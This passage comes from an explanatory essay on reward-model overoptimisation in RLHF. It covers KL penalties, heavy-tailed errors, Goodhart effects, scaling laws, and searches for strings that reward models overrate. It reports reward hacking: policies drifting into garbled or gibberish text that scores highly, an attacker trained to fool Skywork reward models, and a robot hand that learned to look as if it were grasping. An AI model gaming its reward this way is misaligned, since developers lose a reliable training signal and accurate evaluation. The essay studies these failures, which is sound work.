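|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 595 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 119 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 4 means 98% expected agreement, so a lead of 60 would be extraordinary, although the training loss does not rule it out for off-distribution text. The compliment needs a lead of only 0.25. A KL penalty is therefore a strong defence against alien outputs but a weak one against flattery, padding and other common human faults.

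The comparison between single strings makes the penalty look safer than it is. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁹⁹ strings of 133 tokens, the length Kwa and colleagues searched. If many of them score well, their combined probability can be much larger than that of any one string. Suppose the reference policy writes some kind of gibberish once in a million replies, and the reward model scores all of it equally highly. The relevant gap in log probability is then about 14 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. With β at 0.05, a reward lead of 0.7 is enough to make gibberish as common as good answers. So it matters a great deal whether a reward model overrates a few isolated strings or whole families of them.

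The formula also describes an ideal that training only approximates. An isolated string at −1,340 nats would never come up during training, so the policy would not learn to produce it even if its reward outweighed the KL penalty. A family of strings is more dangerous if the policy can approach it gradually, with each step scoring a little better than the last.

### Heavy and light tails

The penalty's protection also depends on how quickly the reward model's mistakes become rare as they get larger. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Other distributions, including the normal, are light-tailed. A value above 100 turns up once in a million draws if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, which gives a heavy tail, but less than once in 10⁴³ draws if the chance is e^(−x), which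 gives a light one.

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. They prove that if the proxy reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily small.

The proof is a construction. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of all responses that score above t until they make up a share c/t of the total. Leave everything else in proportion. Those responses each contribute more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost is roughly

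(c/t) × log((c/t) / (original chance of exceeding t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so dividing it by t makes the KL divergence approach zero as t grows. The next table shows this for c = 10. In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL cost if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | KL cost if it is e^(−t) |
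|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get its extra reward with very little KL divergence by giving absurdly overrated responses very rarely. By a second theorem, if true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. The average proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while true value stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

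The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training unfolds. The policy in the proof is also unlike the scenario of a galaxy full of smileys, since it behaves normally in all but a tiny fraction of its responses.

With light tails, optimising the proxy also raises true value, provided that the error is independent of it. In the formula for the ideal policy, the factor exp((value + error)/β) splits into exp(value/β) times exp(error/β), and with independence each factor acts only on its own part. Error rises, but value rises as much as it would have without it. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 for value and 1 for error, four fifths of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when value has no upper limit, its average under the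 policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

They found the same pattern in a simulation of best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed error, true value kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed error, it typically peaked when n was around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With extremely heavy-tailed error, best-of-n never increased true value.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a reward model's errors probably depend on the kind of response it is scoring. Kwa and colleagues show that even a little dependence can spoil the result. In their example, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses whose value lies between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, yet the very highest proxy scores come almost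 entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. The paper says that the average true value of these top scorers tends to 0. It should tend to 1, since the better middling responses need less error to reach a given score, but in either case true value stops rising however hard one selects. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this sort of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

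### Measurements on Starling 7B

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but Kwa and colleagues thought they were consistent with a light tail.

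Random samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Their method, accelerated coordinate gradient, starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the network's gradients to pick replacements likely to score better. After 1,000 rounds, the best string was gibberish but scored 2.2377, while Llama's ordinary output averaged 0.3329.

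It would still have been a terrible bargain for a KL-penalised policy. Suppose the policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and gives this string the other 1%. The divergence is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.02571, but 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) is 0.019. Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them produces the printed figure, so Llama's average may have been −0.3329, with the minus sign omitted by mistake. Either gain is small next to the KL penalty, which would be 0.67 with β at 0.05, at least 25 times as large. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, the policy could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

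These results support the view that a KL penalty keeps isolated gibberish out, at least for these reward models. They are weaker evidence that reward models have no heavy tails. Starling is small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues covered only a tiny part of the space of strings. They also measured the tail of the reward and inferred that the tail of the error was similar. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain RLHF's success, since errors are probably not independent of quality.

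They also built a case in which the penalty fails. They trained Pythia 1B by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward, which was a reward model's score, treated as the true value, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β automatically to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but had more "the"s than usual. Later the model filled its responses with "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The policy could reach the flaw one extra "the" at a time. The outcome is about as alien as any the smiley-face argument describes, but the experimenters added the flaw deliberately, and they note that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented the outcome.

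### Alternatives to KL

The heavy-tail construction works because KL charges only for the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which charges for the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (π(y)/π₀(y)) − 1, taken over the new policy's responses.

In the two-response example, raising a response's probability from 50% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.64. Raising it from 1% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 3.82 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 80. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, the KL divergence falls towards zero from row to row, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100,000 and then to 100 million.

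This stricter charge gives a guarantee that KL lacks. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure all gains in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

If the bracket is positive, the true reward has gone up. The theorem holds even if the reward model is inaccurate on strange inputs, because the chi-squared term covers the worst case there. Developers would still need to know ρ, and the theorem guarantees nothing when the bracket is negative. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up, restates the resulting advice that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

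The advantage of chi-squared over KL penalties looks small for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with a larger one. The untrained policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. That gap is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment mainly shows that using some penalty matters much more than which one is used.

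When the policy acted over many steps, it made more difference to penalise how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action, rather than its individual decisions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the reference at every decision, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still leave patients far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual decisions left the true score about where it started, at −73 to −75 thousand against −72.6 thousand for the reference policy. A chi-squared version of the other kind of penalty improved it to −47.6 thousand. The two kinds are the same for a single chatbot reply but differ for agents that use tools over long tasks.

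Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that this changes the goal when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, where a policy with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

Use of the KL penalty varies with the source of the reward. It is still normal when the reward comes from a model trained on preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty as typical of RLHF, explaining that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit its errors. This agrees with Lambert's account.

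The KL penalty is more often optional when rewards can be checked automatically. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β for such training, but its basic recipe omits the penalty and includes it only as a variation. Yu and colleagues, as described earlier, also trained without one. Even when the penalty is used, a β of 0.04 is loose if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. That is enough to make almost any real solution likely, but far too little to do the same for a string 1,190 nats away.

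Dropping the KL penalty removes the theoretical limit on how far a policy can move, but the policy does not then jump to the highest-scoring string. Common algorithms restrict how far each update can move it, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found. These restrictions do not limit the total distance, so without a penalty the drift depends on how long training runs and what the policy happens to try.

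## Controlled experiments: the score rises while a trusted measure falls

To study overoptimisation, researchers optimise a policy against one score, the proxy, and use a second score they trust more, the gold reward, only to check the results. If the proxy keeps rising after the gold reward has started to fall, the proxy is no longer a useful guide. Human judgements are the best gold standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so most later experiments have used a second model instead.

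### Summaries rated by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimised the policies against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. As the trusted measure, they had labellers compare each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

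Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

The paper prints samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the reference policy. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary of his post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a greedy roommate follow much the same pattern. Somebody stubbornly does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this harms the poster's life in two respects "thoght wise", and the poster begs for help.

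These summaries fall somewhere between alien and mundane. No person would write them or choose them as a labeller, but they consist mostly of ordinary words and, as Stiennon and colleagues note, still give the rough gist of the post.

The begging in summaries, such as "pls halp", may be an exaggerated form of a reasonable preference. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a request is often a good one. In a separate test of their final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about one time in four. Nobody tested whether this preference led to the begging.

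The policies behind the paper's main results were 14 and 18 nats from the reference policy, well short of the distance at which the text became garbled. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. These policies were also trained against a later reward model with more training data, so distance was not the only difference between them and the policies that produced garbled text.

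### A gold model in place of the labellers

Two years later, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, which let them take far more measurements. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the main runs.

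With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Then

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both constants depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

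Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The formulas tell us where the gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / 2β.

The gain there is α² / 4β. It falls back to zero at d = α / β, where d is twice as large and the KL divergence is therefore four times as large.

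For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d equals β, so the gain is β × d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), where d is e (about 2.7) times as large as it was at that point and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

The coefficients in the next table are invented to show how the formulas work, and do not come from any experiment.

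| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | 20 nats |
| Gain in gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which all the gain is gone | 25 nats (n ≈ 200 billion) | 148 nats |

In this example, a developer who overshot the best-of-n peak and drew 60,000 samples per prompt would still keep 93% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can keep drifting for as long as the run continues.

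### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, as the proxy grew, α stayed nearly the same and β fell steadily. A small change in β can matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gain there from 1.79 to 3.09.

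This supports Christiano's view that the trouble comes from networks and datasets that are too small. But in these formulas, the gold reward eventually starts to fall for any β above zero. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each further improvement required multiplying that size again.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

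Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising, because the smiley-face argument might lead us to expect a more capable searcher to find more of the scorer's mistakes. The result is somewhat reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, and they warn that the trends may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

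Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than the other method to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised against a reward model.

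Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, whatever the size of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, because it allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance without a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

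If these policies were failing in fairly ordinary ways, we would expect the penalty to do little more than slow them down, because it is weak against common faults.

### Why the gold reward falls

To explain the decline, Gao and colleagues used the classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with a reward model |
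|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise | The winner among many similar answers is one that the reward model happened to overrate |
| Extremal | Proxy and goal go together in typical cases but come apart in extreme ones | Longer answers were better in the training data, but the policy's answers are now far longer than any of those |
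| Causal | Proxy and goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds length without adding information |
| Adversarial | An agent games the proxy on purpose | A policy works out how the reward model scores and manipulates it |

The essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the first two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with. If we know how noisy a score is, we can discount high scores accordingly, just as a sensible basketball scout would not expect the tallest recruit to be the best player.

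Gao and colleagues argue that regressional effects alone can't explain their curves, because the gold reward fell. As in the earlier example, normally distributed noise that is independent of quality slows the gold reward's rise but never reverses it. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones and thought their models were too weak for adversarial ones, which left extremal effects. On their account, the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on and towards text where its scores are less reliable. They read β mainly as a measure of this off-distribution failure.

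This is plausible, especially for reinforcement learning, but the argument by elimination has a gap. Kwa and colleagues' results suggest that heavy-tailed noise, or errors that depend on quality, could contribute to the decline even on familiar text. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the noise determines whether the law holds in a weak form, where too much optimisation is useless, or a strong form, where it does harm.

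"Off-distribution" also fits best-of-n less well, because the same policy that wrote the training responses writes all the candidates.

Not every flawed proxy produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case from Wahi (2026) that resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law. A prompt change raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to imitate wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

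### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant.

Here β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The developer can therefore put the policy's log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons, without a separate scorer or reinforcement learning.

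In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped losses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, at seven penalty strengths. The gold measure was GPT-4's comparison of the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

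With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Penalising length did not remove this pattern, so writing too much was not the only cause of the decline.

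Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence that the curves rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for either equation.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which very different policies can minimise equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them 10% each and C the other 80%.

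Something similar happened in a small artificial task, where a policy made one of three choices at each step and learned from a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences not in the data, while the two sequences in the data became less likely.

DPO never uses a scorer to rate the policy's new outputs during training, so the policy has no opportunity to search for the scorer's mistakes. It can still drift into text that the training data don't cover, and its quality rises and then falls in the same way. A falling curve is therefore not enough to show that an optimiser has found a scorer's mistakes.

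### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

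√min(log M, K).

They get there by treating optimisation as picking the best item from a pool. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m items is about σ × √(2 log m) above average when m is large. A budget of K nats lets a policy pick the best of about e^K responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data are silent about all the others. The smaller pool sets the limit:

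gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm and the square root together mean that extra data raises the upper limit slowly. With σ and p both equal to 1 and plenty of KL budget, the limit is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests that developers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

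To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

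For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the proposed law, although the larger proxies favoured √(log M). Adding noise that changed about a third of the preference labels weakened the fits to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The new law levels off and never falls because it describes the best result a developer can get by stopping at the right point. Aouad and colleagues recorded the top of each curve and left out what came after it, so the law is consistent with earlier results that show a fall.

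Their proof that the limit is nearly achievable also uses an unusually well-behaved scorer, which gives exactly the average score to any response that does not appear in the comparisons. This scorer has no squiggles, because it never rates an unfamiliar response highly. Real reward models are not guaranteed to behave this way. The 2026 law therefore adds an estimate of how much data can help, and leaves the decline beyond the peak as Gao and colleagues described it. Like Gao and colleagues, the 2026 paper collected no new human judgements. It also trained no policies, but it simulated the ideal KL-penalised policy by reweighting samples.

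### How far to trust the gold model

Except for the summaries that people rated, every curve in these experiments depends on a learned gold model. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, both scores rise together and the curves don't reveal it. The risk is highest when the two models are similar. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and trained the proxies on the gold model's labels.

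An example from their best-of-n experiment shows how this can happen. A proxy with 12 million parameters scores answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
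| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The best answer appears at n = 10, but at larger n the proxy scores a tornado higher. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so by its scores the search ended in success at n = 30,000, though most people would say it had gone wrong long before. One riddle proves little about the averages, which are much smoother, but it shows that a gold score can miss an error any reader would notice. It also gives some idea of the outputs behind these declining curves, since the wrong answers are fluent English sentences with nothing alien about them.

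A deeper limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same feedback would presumably have scored it highly. This is the failure in Yudkowsky's second objection, where the scorer learns exactly what people reward and the result is still wrong. Comparing two models trained on the same kind of judgement cannot detect it.

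In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) faced the same difficulty with newer models and creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's verdicts. Some of these reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, while others gave only a verdict. Policies then wrote stories and learned from the small judges' choices between them.

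The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. These results suggest that held-out comparisons can mislead when the judges differ in kind.

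Some older findings held up. Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Overoptimisation also persisted. One policy trained with a reasoning judge had an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses, that peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat its later self about 85% of the time. But policy size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. With a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

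The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as all the others, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility. When they used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare the two kinds of policy, the ones trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage.

They also looked at the stories from one of the settings where the verdict-only judge had done better. When the policy's gold rating was at its peak, before any decline, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

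## Direct search for the text a reward model scores highest

In the experiments described so far, a policy did the searching, so it could find only text that it was likely to write at some point in training. Researchers can also search a reward model directly. They systematically try responses to a prompt and keep whatever scores highest, whether or not any language model would have written it. This is the closest available test of whether people would reject the text that reward models score highest.

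### Every possible one-token answer

The one-token test by Christian and colleagues was an exhaustive search of this kind. It scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so it could not have missed the highest-scoring one-token answer to that prompt. Reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000. The test covered ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models.

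The top answers were mostly sensible ones that a person might give. In a 2-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored highest, and "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" were also near the top. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest.

The lowest scores in the smaller model went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and in the larger one mostly to fragments of computer code. A labeller would also reject nearly all of these. But names of minority groups were among the lowest scorers too, and the larger model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. These mistakes are serious, but they differ from the ones in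 the smiley-face argument because an optimiser moves away from text that scores too low. The likely result is a policy that avoids mentioning certain people.

One of the ten models, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, gave high scores to odder tokens. It too scored "LOVE" highest, but second place went to a control token that marks the end of a text, which amounts to an empty answer. The code fragment ".Nullable" came sixth, and "InterruptedException" was also in the top twenty. When Christian and colleagues added each token's score as the best thing ever to its score as the worst thing ever, this model's top five included "recursion" and "Belgium". So a few small squiggles exist even among single tokens, but none of the ten models ranked one first.

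### Disagreement between reward models

The ten models differed a good deal in what they ranked highly. To compare them with each other and with people, Christian and colleagues used about 7,500 items and 1.8 million human comparisons from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

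Between two reward models, τ averaged 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it averaged 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The human ranking is a rough standard, since the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not. Still, some of the differences are hard to explain by these limitations. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The model that gave high scores to code fragments ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. "Universe", the visitors' first choice, had an average rank of 320 among the models.

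Nearly all these models had done well on the same benchmark, so a good benchmark result evidently only loosely determines which tokens a model ranks highest. Part of the variation comes from the base language models. Reward models built on the same base ranked tokens more similarly than their benchmark positions would predict. Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common words, even though word frequency is irrelevant to the question.

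### Longer answers from a gradient search

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 17 quadrillion possible answers of just three tokens, too many to try them all. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore used a gradient-guided search on the 2-billion-parameter model, similar to the one Kwa and colleagues ran on Starling 7B.

The short answers the search found were familiar words with decoration. "LOVE" between double asterisks, which many chat programs display as bold type, scored about 9.0, roughly twice the plain word's score. For a longer answer about the best thing ever, the search started from a row of x's and ended at "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68. For the worst thing ever, the search produced a string that starts with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!"

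These answers are on topic, but no labeller would call them good. They have the familiar bold type, cheerfulness and self-praise of an overeager chatbot, but they are ungrammatical. The search started from a meaningless string and moved towards language. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest scores instead, they ended up with strings of programming terms. In this model, at these lengths, the reward seems to increase from code-like nonsense to something close to English.

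The experiment doesn't show whether the bad strings score higher than good ones, because Christian and colleagues did not report a score for a well-written answer of the same length. They call the multi-token search a proof of concept, and limited computing power kept it small.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The results are different for much longer responses. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two recent reward models from Skywork, each with 8 billion parameters. One is based on Llama 3.1 and came first on RewardBench 2. The other is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

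Zhang and colleagues train a language model as the attacker. It writes a response in ordinary language, and a fixed remapping then turns the response into gibberish by replacing its tokens with others, much as a substitution cipher replaces letters. The reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write responses that score well. Because the remapping never changes, all the improvement comes from the attacker learning which words turn into high-scoring gibberish. Training runs with the KL penalty switched off and requires only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

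They tried two kinds of remapping. One decodes the attacker's token IDs with a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles a single vocabulary at random. They tested on 100 prompts, with eight responses each, and counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Llama-based model: share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Qwen-based model: share above GPT-5 |
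|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, tokens read with another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 responses scored far higher than GPT-5's on the Llama-based model. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 26.3 points means odds of about 260 billion to one that a labeller would prefer the gibberish. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning response repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among punctuation and scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

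This is the strongest evidence so far that reward models have alien optima. The strings are nothing like the padding or flattery that labellers sometimes reward, and no labeller would have chosen them. They also score higher than competent answers, as the smiley-face argument requires. However, GPT-5 wrote those answers without optimising them for these reward models. Zhang and colleagues did not search equally hard for the highest-scoring readable answer, so we don't know how close a readable answer could come to 43.78.

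Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both reward models. The 1.0% that beat GPT-5 on the Qwen-based model amounts to eight responses out of 800, which could all come from a single prompt where GPT-5's own answer scored badly. Before any training, the remapped text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and only nine of the 800 responses beat GPT-5. The reward model had therefore learned to give most gibberish a low score, as we might hope of a network that started out as a language model. The exceptions were rare enough that only optimisation found them reliably.

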